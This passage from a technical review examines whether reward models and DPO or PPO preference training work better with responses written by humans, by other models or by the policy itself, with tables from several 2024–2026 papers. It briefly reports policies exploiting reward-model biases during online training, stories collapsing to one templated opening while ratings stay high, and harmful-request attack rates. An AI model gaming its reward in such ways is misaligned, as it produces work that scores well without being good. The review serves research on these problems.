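$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\operatorname*{median}_{p\neq m}\, s_p(y\mid x)$$

For example, if $m$ gives a 400-byte response a log-probability of −0.20 per byte and the panel's median is −0.25, then $\Delta s_m$ is 0.05. Over the whole response, the difference is 20 units of log-probability, which means $m$ gives the response nearly 500 million times the probability implied by the panel's median.

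Fein and colleagues then computed the Spearman rank correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward model's score for five reward models and ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The test data were 4,800 responses from a pool of 24 models to real users' chatbot requests.

The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual language models. Squaring these values suggests that style is associated with roughly 1% of the variance in reward ranks on average, and 4% to 16% for those individual models. Some of the best current reward models were about as sensitive to style as an old one built on DeBERTa, a much smaller text model.

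These effects are real but modest, far smaller than they would be if the reward model relied on authorship alone. They could still matter once a policy optimises against the score. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and half the responses have the favoured style. If style explains 1% of the variance, the favoured style adds 0.6 points to a response's score. If it explains 16%, the favoured style adds 2.4 points, slightly more than the ln 9 in the example. In a fixed test set, other differences between responses largely mask such a bonus, but a policy in training can gain it on every prompt.

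Fein and colleagues did not train reward models on different sources, so the correlations don't show where the sensitivity comes from. They suspect it comes from the open preference datasets, in which Llama, Qwen and Gemma models wrote many of the responses. The correlations may instead reflect quality. If text typical of strong models is better than text typical of weak ones, even a perfect reward model would show both positive and negative correlations.

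Sensitivity to model style looks difficult to remove. For biases about length or confident wording, Fein and colleagues found a single direction in the reward model's internal activations that carried much of the bias, and projecting it out reduced the bias with little loss of accuracy. They class model style among the biases that are hard to remove this way, because it is mixed up with the content of the response.

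A test in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of training data. Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses that eight language models gave to 977 prompts, then converted the scores to ranks because each reward model has its own scale. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the reward models ranked responses from their own base model or its relatives slightly higher than other reward models did.

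The preference data mattered too. Reward models trained on the preference data for Tulu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on the Skywork dataset did. The Tulu data includes responses that a Tulu model wrote, which may explain the difference, but the two datasets also differ in prompts and labels. The lean towards the base model remained when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data, so changing the source of the responses would probably not remove all of it.

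### Human stories against model stories

In preliminary experiments for *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for fiction on pairs of human-written and model-written stories. Training converged quickly, and the reward model performed poorly. They attribute this to the large quality gap and the surface differences between the two kinds of story, but they give no figures for these runs.

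The authorship shortcut predicts this pattern. The loss falls fast because an easy feature separates chosen from rejected responses. Once the reward model scores the chosen response five points higher, the pair's gradient is just over 1% of its size at a tie, so a subtler difference in plot or character in the same pair has almost no effect on the reward model.

Xia and colleagues replaced the direct pairs with three other kinds and added a large set of ordinary pairs, in which one model judged two stories written by other models. The total was about 100,000 pairs.

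| Method | Chosen story | Rejected story | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared premise | The more popular of two similar human stories | The less popular one | About 6,000 |
| Limited rewriting | A human story | A model's rewrite that changes only certain aspects, such as the ending | About 30,000 |
| Guided continuation | A model's continuation, written with the human original as a guide | A model's continuation without the guide | About 10,000 |
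| Model judgement | The model-written story that another model prefers | The other model-written story | The remainder |

Only the rewriting method still pairs a human-written story with a model-written one. The model's rewrite stays close to the original, so the two versions should differ less on the surface than two independent stories would. But the human version is always chosen, so the reward model could still learn to detect the model's edits.

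They tested the result on a new benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the preferred story out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Their reward model based on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0% and the one based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.4%, while GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored 66.3%. Existing reward models scored between 14.9% and 49.7%, and several did worse than guessing. The existing models also did worse when a human had written the preferred story and models had written the other three than when models had written all four.

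The new reward models did better on these items, which pair a human story with a model's, but that alone is weak evidence that they had learned to recognize better writing. The human story is always the right answer in these items, as it is in the 30,000 rewriting pairs, so a reward model that only rewarded human authorship would also score well.

A best-of-16 test is more convincing because one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote all the stories, so the reward models couldn't use authorship to choose between them. It wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and human annotators ranked them. Xia and colleagues' reward models chose a lower-ranked story than a rival reward model did in fewer than 30% of comparisons. They must have learned something about quality differences between stories by the same model, though the experiment doesn't show which kinds of training pairs they learned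 this from.

A clean comparison of human-written and model-written training responses would keep the prompts, labellers, number of pairs and quality gap the same, and change only who wrote the responses. It would measure how well each reward model ranks the policy's own output. StoryAlign, *One Bias After Another* and *RewardBench 2* don't do this. The quality gap would be the hardest to match, because people and models tend to make different mistakes.

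### Judges trained on the policy's own responses

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison of different models as sources. It uses generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning about a response before scoring it. One experiment kept the reward model and its training method the same and changed only the model that wrote the training responses.

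In the on-policy version, the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 responses to each of a set of mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a simple program to check. GPT-OSS-120B labelled each response as correct or incorrect. Aggarwal and colleagues balanced the two labels, which left 18,774 examples. They then trained the judge, Qwen3-32B, by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise.

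In the off-policy versions, the responses came from either Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the paper describes as weaker, or the stronger Qwen3-8B. Each trained judge then scored the policy's new responses, without reference answers, while the policy trained on 3,000 problems. The table gives the trained policy's accuracy, in percent, on problems from five mathematics competitions.

| Judge | Who wrote its training responses | AIME24 | AIME25 | BRUMO25 | HMMT24 | HMMT25 | Average |
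|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 45.2 | 36.2 | 49.8 | 23.3 | 21.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | – | 54.4 | 43.5 | 53.8 | 26.7 | 31.0 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.1 | 44.4 | 49.0 | 26.9 | 28.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | Qwen3-8B | 55.0 | 45.8 | 50.0 | 23.6 | 27.7 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | Qwen3-1.7B (the policy) | 57.9 | 44.2 | 54.2 | 33.3 | 27.5 | 43.4 |

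All three trained judges became more accurate on held-out responses from their own training source and improved the policy well beyond its starting point. But only the judge trained on the policy's own responses was more useful than the same model, Qwen3-32B, prompted without training. The two judges trained on other models' responses were slightly less useful than the prompted model.

The authorship shortcut can't explain this result, because each judge was trained on responses from a single model, half of them correct, so authorship couldn't predict the label. The judges probably learned to spot their source's typical mistakes, which differ between models. Using a stronger source didn't help, and the two off-policy judges were less than a point apart.

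The margins are small and warrant caution. The on-policy judge leads the prompted one by 1.5 points on average, and 1.3 of those points come from HMMT24 alone. It leads there by 6.6 points, equivalent to two problems in a set of 30, but trails by 3.5 points on HMMT25. Its leads of 2.3 and 3.0 points over the off-policy judges come almost entirely from BRUMO25 and HMMT24.

Other results support the finding that on-policy training helps a strong judge. When the judge could see reference answers, training it on the policy's responses raised the policy's average from 41.2 to 43.2, compared with prompting alone. On physics problems, which were not in the training data, the policy's score rose from 16.5 to 18.8 without reference answers and from 18.3 to 19.4 with them. These comparisons include no off-policy judge, so the evidence that training on other sources doesn't help is weaker.

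On-policy responses did not help a weak judge either. Aggarwal and colleagues repeated the training with a judge the same size as the policy, which tests whether Qwen3-1.7B can learn to grade its own responses.

| Judge | Policy's average with the judge prompted only | Policy's average after training the judge on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9 | 43.4 |

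Training raised the large judge's accuracy on held-out responses by about 10 points but barely raised the small judge's. This is presumably because examples can teach a judge which mistakes to look for only if it is already capable of finding them.

These results come only from mathematics, where each response is right or wrong, and a larger model supplied the labels. Aggarwal and colleagues expect similar gains on open-ended requests but left testing this to future work. All three sources of responses were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how a judge trained on human solutions would perform.

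### High benchmark scores, weak results in PPO

Developers who don't train their own reward model often pick one by its score on a benchmark, which measures accuracy on a fixed set of responses from other models. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users. In most of its six categories, a reward model has to find the one good response among four.

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts its usefulness. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model, on seven standard tests. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with best-of-16 performance (0.87).

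They then used 17 reward models to train that same model with PPO. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and the published version that the Allen Institute trained with DPO scored 60.3. The table shows seven of the 17 reward models. The two downstream columns average different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
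|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, same listed settings | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, three passes at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

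Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 responses, but using it in PPO barely improved the policy. PPO with another reward model, which scored 23 points lower on the benchmark, raised the policy's score to 60.2. A low benchmark score still suggested a problem with the reward model. The three that Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on reversed labels had the lowest benchmark scores, and their PPO results ranged from 38.0 to 56.4.

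Malik and colleagues describe the reward models in the last three rows as "off-policy" or as trained on out-of-distribution prompts. They call a reward model off-policy if it descends from a different model than the policy does. This lineage is distinct from the source of the responses, and the experiment is much more informative about lineage.

The Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models trained on Tulu data learned from the same pairs with the same settings and differ only in their starting model, but the Llama-based one led to a PPO result 3 to 4 points lower. The two starting models are closely related, since both were developed from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The two Tulu-based runs with the same listed settings differ by 0.8 points, which suggests that the 3-to-4-point gap is more than noise. Malik and colleagues also tried a weaker KL penalty for the mismatched reward models, and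 the gap remained.

The Skywork row is more informative about data but doesn't isolate the effect of the responses. Compared with the Tulu-only rows, it changes the prompts, the responses, the labels and the number of pairs (about 80,000 instead of 270,000). The result could reflect a benefit from the policy's own responses, some of which are in the Tulu data, or a benefit from familiar prompts. Adding the Skywork pairs to the Tulu pairs didn't make the PPO results worse, so the Skywork-only reward model probably lacked something that the Tulu data supplies.

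Best-of-16 and PPO can give different results because they test a reward model on different responses. Best-of-16 chooses among samples from the starting checkpoint, and its KL divergence from that checkpoint is at most $\ln 16-15/16$, or about 1.8. If the reward model overrates a kind of response that the checkpoint writes once in 10,000 times, only about 0.16% of sets of 16 will contain one. PPO trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses more often, so it can make this kind of response common after sampling it once.

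Aggarwal and colleagues saw a similar mismatch with a reward model from outside their project. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B topped Malik and colleagues' list with a score of 84.1, but training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with it raised the policy's average only from 35.2 to 36.0. Using Qwen3-1.7B itself as the prompted judge raised the average to 38.8. The Skywork model scores responses without written reasoning, which may make it less accurate on hard mathematics regardless of the responses it was trained on.

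### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

Accuracy on a fixed test set can mislead a developer choosing between checkpoints of one judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied judges of creative writing trained on pairs of human-written stories from Reddit. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge learned to predict which story had more votes, and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then relabelled human-written pairs to train smaller judges. Each smaller judge labelled fresh pairs from a policy, and the policy was trained on them with DPO.

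In one test, a 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on human-written test pairs rose steadily during training, from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. But the gold judge rated the policy trained with the step-250 checkpoint higher than the one trained with the step-300 checkpoint.

They also compared two ways to train a judge. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning and learned by reinforcement learning, while "answer-only" judges gave just the verdict and learned by supervised fine-tuning. Thinking judges were more accurate on the human-written pairs at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak Elo rating. The average lead was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons.

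The policies trained by thinking judges also declined more after their peak. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, training the thinking judge raised its test accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with this judge peaked at 803 Elo points but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 reached at that step by a policy trained with the untrained judge.

All the judges learned from human stories and then ranked a model's stories, so the experiment can't show whether judges trained on the policy's own stories would have done better. It also changes the judges' training method and format together, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Raychev and colleagues suggest that the thinking judges may have learned reasoning that gives the right verdict on human stories but isn't reliable on the policy's stories, though they haven't tested this.

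The gold judge is an answer-only model that learned from human stories, so it may miss the same flaws as the answer-only judges it favoured. Raychev and colleagues ran no human evaluation, but they did have a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, taken from the point in training where the gold judge rated each policy highest. The answer-only side won 42, or 52.5% (95% confidence interval 41.7% to 63.1%), which is compatible with no advantage. Malik and colleagues' PPO results support the finding that a more accurate judge is not always more useful, but the claim that answer-only judges are better rests on this one gold judge.

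The policy's stories also lost variety despite their high ratings. With the policy and the answer-only judge both at 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. Accuracy on pairs of human-written stories doesn't measure how a judge treats such a template. A more relevant check is to sample fresh pairs from the policy during training, have people label them, and measure the judge's accuracy on those. Four hundred pairs would be enough to estimate an accuracy of 75% with a standard error of about 2 points. Raychev and colleagues couldn't reliably compute even the gold judge's version of this accuracy, because their saved records didn't identify which prompt and responses each verdict belonged to.

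## Training experiments that change who wrote the responses

The most direct way to measure the effect of the response source is to train the same policy several times on the same prompts, with responses from a different source each time. Most researchers who have done this used DPO, where changing the source affects both the implicit reward and the policy, so their experiments measure only the combined effect.

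### Early comparisons of whole datasets

Ivison and colleagues (2024) also grouped the 14 preference datasets by origin. The average benchmark score was 56.8 before DPO. After DPO, it was between 56.9 and 61.0 with synthetic datasets, between 51.5 and 58.1 with human datasets, and 56.9 and 57.8 with two datasets scraped from the web.

In these figures, "human" refers to the source of the labels, so the figures don't show that model-written responses work better than human-written ones. The human group includes Anthropic's dialogues and Chatbot Arena, where models wrote the responses. Only the web datasets, from Reddit and StackExchange, consist of text that people wrote. Training on StackExchange raised the truthfulness score from 56.6 to 67.4 but lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 39.6.

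The newer Chatbot Arena data gave the lowest average because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers prefer more toxic responses, which would be a problem with the labels rather than the source of the responses. Ivison and colleagues also trained models on subsets of UltraFeedback and concluded that the quality of the judgements mattered more than the quality of the models that wrote the responses.

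Some of their runs used the same preference pairs for DPO and for PPO, which also trains on fresh responses from the policy. Across five datasets, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The PPO-trained policies were also much more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step. Fresh responses may suit some tasks better than others, but PPO and DPO also differ in their loss, so the effect can't be confirmed from these runs.

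### Seven recipes for the same 10,000 prompts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, kept the prompts and the optimiser fixed. They first fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They then built preference pairs for 10,000 prompts in seven ways and trained every model on each version of the pairs with DPO.

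With prompts from UltraFeedback, the choice of recipe barely affected the average score on five general benchmarks. The average ranged from 56% to 58% for Llama-3.1-8B and was 63% with every recipe for Qwen-2.5-7B. But these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, which preference training hardly affects. In the comparison of 14 datasets, no dataset changed the factuality score by as much as one point. The averages also hide opposite changes on individual tests. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 50% on TruthfulQA and 37% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, compared with 39% and 43% when it trained on its own responses.

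The recipes gave very different results with prompts from SafeRLHF. The safety test used 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that a model should refuse. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Who compares the two | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
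| Policy's best | Policy's worst | Reward model | 16% | 14% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the pool | Reward model | 30% | 22% |
| SafeRLHF's chosen | SafeRLHF's rejected | People | 27% | 26% |
| Best from a pool of six similar models | Worst from the pool | Reward model | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-4o's | Policy's | No one | 56% | 54% |
| A larger open model's | Policy's | No one | 50% | 55% |
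| SafeRLHF's chosen | Policy's | No one | 64% | 57% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs. They repeated the experiment with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and reached the same conclusion.

The recipes in the last three rows change the source of the responses and also remove the labeller. They always label the outside response as preferred, even when the policy's own response is safer. Authorship then predicts every label, which is the most extreme version of the authorship shortcut, so the high rates in these rows don't show that GPT-4o's responses are bad training data.

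The original SafeRLHF pairs and the recipe in the last row have the same chosen responses, but the recipe replaces the dataset's rejected responses with the policy's own. This brings the data closer to the policy, yet it raised average attack success from 26% to 57%. In the original pairs, the same group of models had written both responses, and people had compared them.

This could weaken a policy's refusals. Suppose the policy refuses 70% of harmful requests and GPT-4o independently refuses 95%. Both refuse in about two thirds of the pairs, and these pairs contain no information about whether to refuse. DPO still lowers the probability of the policy's refusal relative to GPT-4o's. If the policy doesn't learn to write GPT-4o's version, some of the lost probability may go to harmful answers.

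Wang and colleagues call SafeRLHF's chosen responses "human-chosen", which can also mislead. People picked these responses from text written by models based on Alpaca. None of the seven recipes tests human-written text.

### Own responses against a pool of eleven

A fairer comparison is between the policy's own responses and the pool of 11, because a reward model labels the pairs in both. Training on the policy's own responses gave a lower attack rate in all six models.

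| Policy | Own responses | Pool of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27% | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29% | 39% |

With only 100 requests per rate, the 14-point difference for Llama-3.1-8B is about 2.4 standard errors, and the differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be noise. If the source made no difference and the six results were independent, all six differences would have the same sign about one time in 32. The results aren't fully independent, because every policy received the same 100 requests.

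An alternative measure in the appendix contradicts the result. It counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of common refusal phrases. By this measure, the pool of 11 did as well as or better than the model's own responses for every model. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, the attack success rate was 12% with the pool and 68% with the model's own responses.

The judge's scores are probably more reliable, since a keyword list can miss an unusual refusal. In one example, the policy trained on the pool opens with "Sorry, but I can't", while the policy trained on its own responses calls the instruction inappropriate for the platform. Both refuse, but the first uses more standard wording. Average harmfulness scores are also lower with own responses in all six models, though for Mistral-7B-v0.3 the difference is only 1.30 against 1.32. The evidence suggests that own responses have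 a moderate safety advantage over the pool, much smaller than their advantage over GPT-4o's responses in pairs without a labeller.

### Linear separability

To look for the cause in the preference pairs, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. The classifier adds up weighted features of a response and compares the total with a threshold, so it succeeds only if a fairly simple cue separates the two groups.

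When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the policy wrote the rejected ones, the classifier scored nearly all chosen responses close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones close to 0. When the policy wrote both, the two sets of scores overlapped. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps on the GPT-4o pairs, but it declined slowly and stayed fairly high on the policy's own pairs.

They then plotted the classifier's loss against attack success for all six models and the different recipes. Attack success was high where the classifier separated the responses almost perfectly, lowest where it separated them moderately well, and somewhat higher where it could hardly separate them. They suggest that hard-to-separate pairs contain too weak a safety signal or contradictory labels.

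The pattern fits the authorship shortcut, but separability is only a warning sign. If every chosen response refused and every rejected one complied, a classifier could separate them by their refusal phrases, and a policy that learned this cue would be safer. The points in the plot also cluster by recipe, since each recipe has its own typical separability and way of assigning labels. Three recipes have no labeller, so the plot can't distinguish the effect of easy cues from that of missing judgements.

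Wang and colleagues tried to find the cue by removing three candidates, one at a time, from the recipe that pairs SafeRLHF's chosen responses with the policy's own.

| Control | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Match the average length of chosen and rejected responses | 49% |
| Delete stray markers, speaker labels and list symbols | 60% |
| Keep only pairs in which GPT-4 rates both responses equally relevant | 53% |

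The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of these changes is distinguishable from zero. The policy may use a subtler feature, or switch to another cue when one disappears. All three controls also kept the rule that the outside response always wins. A more informative test would keep the GPT-4o responses and use the reward model to choose between them and the policy's.

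### A stronger source for weak and strong policies

Off-policy responses look better in experiments that use a labeller and measure general helpfulness. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a policy's own responses with those of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model. It scored five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt with the reward model ArmoRM and paired the best with the worst. All five came from the same source, so authorship couldn't predict the label.

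One of the policies was a version of Mistral-7B that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but little other post-training. Training it on a larger model's responses gave it a clearly higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than training it on its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had both been thoroughly post-trained, had higher win rates when trained on their own responses.

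| Policy | Before DPO | Qwen2.5-72B's responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.6% | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 47.9% | 65.8% | 68.4% |

Models gained more from their own responses than from the larger model's, but the difference was small compared with the gains from either source. The larger model's responses produced about 95% of the improvement that the model's own responses did for Llama-3, and 87% for Gemma. The choice of outside model mattered more. Gemma reached 65.9% with Llama-3.3-70B's responses but only 57.2% with Athene-70B's, more than 11 points below its score with its own responses.

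Wang, Li and colleagues measured how closely a response fits the policy with a consistency weight:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The numerator is the policy's probability for the next token in the response. The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point. If the policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the denominator is 0.54, and their ratios are 1.30, 0.37 and 0.19. The weight is the geometric mean of these ratios over the response. It is usually above 0.9 for a policy's own responses and below 0.6 for another model's.

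Wang, Li and colleagues propose taking the first two, four or eight tokens of a response from the 72B model and letting the policy write the rest. These few tokens can change the whole response. When asked to describe a specific event, the policy refused, but when it had to continue from "A few years ago", it described one in detail. The method brought Gemma to 71.9% and Llama-3 to 50.6%, higher than using responses from either source alone. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because they tuned its learning rate and prefix length but took the settings for training on the policy's own responses from earlier work.

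### Stages of alignment

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) give a general account of when the order reverses. They trained three policies for two rounds, using either UltraFeedback's responses or the policy's own in each round. PairRM, a preference model, labelled all the pairs. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr (7B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
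|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback | – | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | – | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | UltraFeedback | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 gained more from its own responses in every round. Phi-2 did better with UltraFeedback throughout, though all the differences were small. Zephyr here is a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, much like the one in the *InCo-DPO* experiment. It gained more from UltraFeedback at first and then more from its own responses. Training it on UltraFeedback and then on its own responses gave 33.3%, compared with 22.2% for the reverse order.

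Sun and colleagues divide training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the policy rarely writes good responses, so it needs varied examples from elsewhere. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already writes reasonably good responses and benefits more from high-quality ones.

They also trained Zephyr on responses from a third source, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of distance from the policy. These responses are off-policy for Zephyr and, by the paper's measures, better than UltraFeedback's but less varied.

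| Responses | Gain from the initial checkpoint | Gain after a first round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Own | 5.6 points | 12.5 points |

When training started from the initial checkpoint, Zephyr gained no more from Llama-3's better responses than from its own, and less than half as much as it gained from UltraFeedback's. This suggests that variety matters early on, though the larger quality gap within UltraFeedback's pairs may explain the result instead. Those pairs often contain one strong and one weak response, while two samples from Llama-3 are usually closer in quality.

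In the second round, training on the model's own responses gave a length-adjusted win rate about 4 points higher than training on Llama-3's responses. Without the length adjustment, the final win rates were 36.9% and 37.0%, so the advantage depends on the adjustment.

Sun and colleagues also propose a test for choosing the source. For each prompt, the preference model compares each of two policy responses with each of two off-policy ones. If the policy's responses win more than half of these comparisons, the developer should train on them. Llama-3's responses won 62% to 69% of the comparisons, and Phi-2's won 23% to 25%. Zephyr's won 40% at the start and 66% after a round of training on UltraFeedback.

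The test correctly predicted the better source in eight of these nine cases. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, when the policy won 58% of comparisons but gained less from its own responses (5.5 points) than from UltraFeedback (8.5 points). Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to quality, because the policy's responses won only 46% of the time after an adjustment for length, but that amounts to changing the measure after seeing the result. The test also correctly predicted that UltraFeedback would be better for two more weak policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, at all three checkpoints of each. Only Zephyr's win rate crossed 50%, so the evidence for a transition between stages comes from one model.

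The boundary also depends on the outside source, so the same checkpoint can be in the first stage relative to a strong model's responses and in the second relative to a weak model's. In practice, the test measures which source the labeller prefers, and the *InCo-DPO* results show where that rule fails. Qwen2.5-72B's responses had a higher average reward than Gemma's, so the test would probably have favoured them, but Gemma improved more when trained on its own responses.

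### Mathematics, code and open-ended requests

The best source could instead depend on the task. Li and Khashabi (2025) tested this in *SIMPLEMIX*, partly because of the pattern in Ivison and colleagues' PPO results. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-SFT on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's responses or the policy's own. A 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled both sets of responses. They then split the AlpacaEval 2.0 results by type of request.

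| Type of request | Advantage of own responses, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|
| Coding | +7.0 points |
| Mathematics | +5.7 points |
| Creative writing | −2.9 points |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 points |

Response length doesn't seem to explain the split, because the advantage of the policy's own responses didn't grow with their length. Li and Khashabi suggest that these responses help on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, while outside responses help on tasks where many different answers are good.

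These differences are uncertain because the full benchmark has only 805 prompts. In a category of 100 prompts, a win rate of 28% would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The advantage in coding is plausible, but the deficits in creative writing and recommendations could be noise. A model judges which of two answers is better, even for mathematics, so the benchmark doesn't directly measure correctness.

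Across all request types, the two sources performed about equally well. Drawing responses from both with equal probability worked better than using either alone with the same number of pairs.

| Policy and dataset | Before DPO | Off-policy | Own | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |
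| Tulu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |

The mixture also beat HyPO, which adds unlabelled samples from the policy to DPO, in all four settings. On a set of eight other benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and common sense, the mixture scored 0.4 to 1.4 points higher than either source alone.

These results don't fit the two-stage account well. Tulu-3-8B-SFT had only gone through supervised fine-tuning and started at 8.5%, almost the same as Zephyr, but it gained no more from UltraFeedback than from its own responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained slightly less from its own responses than from UltraFeedback, although the similar Llama-3 model in Sun and colleagues' first round gained three times as much from its own. The two groups used different labellers, so the labeller may affect which source works better.

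### A weaker source in seven languages

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) replaced a policy's own responses with those of a smaller model. They translated 20,000 English instructions into six other European languages and sampled 64 responses to each. They chose the response with the highest reward and rejected the one whose reward was closest to two standard deviations below the average, which avoids pairing the best response with an extreme failure. They trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on pairs of its own responses and then on pairs of aya-3B's responses built in the same way.

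They measured the results on EuroEval, a set of reading, knowledge and reasoning tests. Averaged over the seven languages, the gains were:

| Training | Own responses | aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| One language at a time | 0.7 points | 0.1 points |
| All languages together | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

The model's own responses did better in five of the seven languages under both kinds of training. But the absolute gains are tiny, and the gap in the top row comes entirely from Italian. EuroLLM's Italian average rose by 3.6 points, mostly because one of the three Italian tests jumped from 52.6 to 62.0. Without Italian, both sources gave gains of about 0.2 points. In the bottom row, Italian was the worst language for the model's own responses, and leaving it out widens the gap to about 0.7 points for own responses against 0.2 for the other source.

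Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that it matters whether the policy wrote the responses, not how good they are. Their experiment can't separate the two, because aya-3B is both a different model from the policy and a weaker one. The natural check would be to train aya-3B on EuroLLM's stronger responses, but they report no such run. A policy can gain from pairs in which both responses are worse than its own, so aya-3B's weakness may not be the whole reason for the result, but it remains a possible reason.

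Another experiment, on Danish only, regenerated responses during training. DPO on responses from the starting checkpoint gained about 0.6 points by step 200, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score. The paper's suggested explanation is that the policy exploited the reward model's biases when it received live scores. The online run also sampled 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, which left fewer responses to form pairs from.

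### Distance, quality or task?

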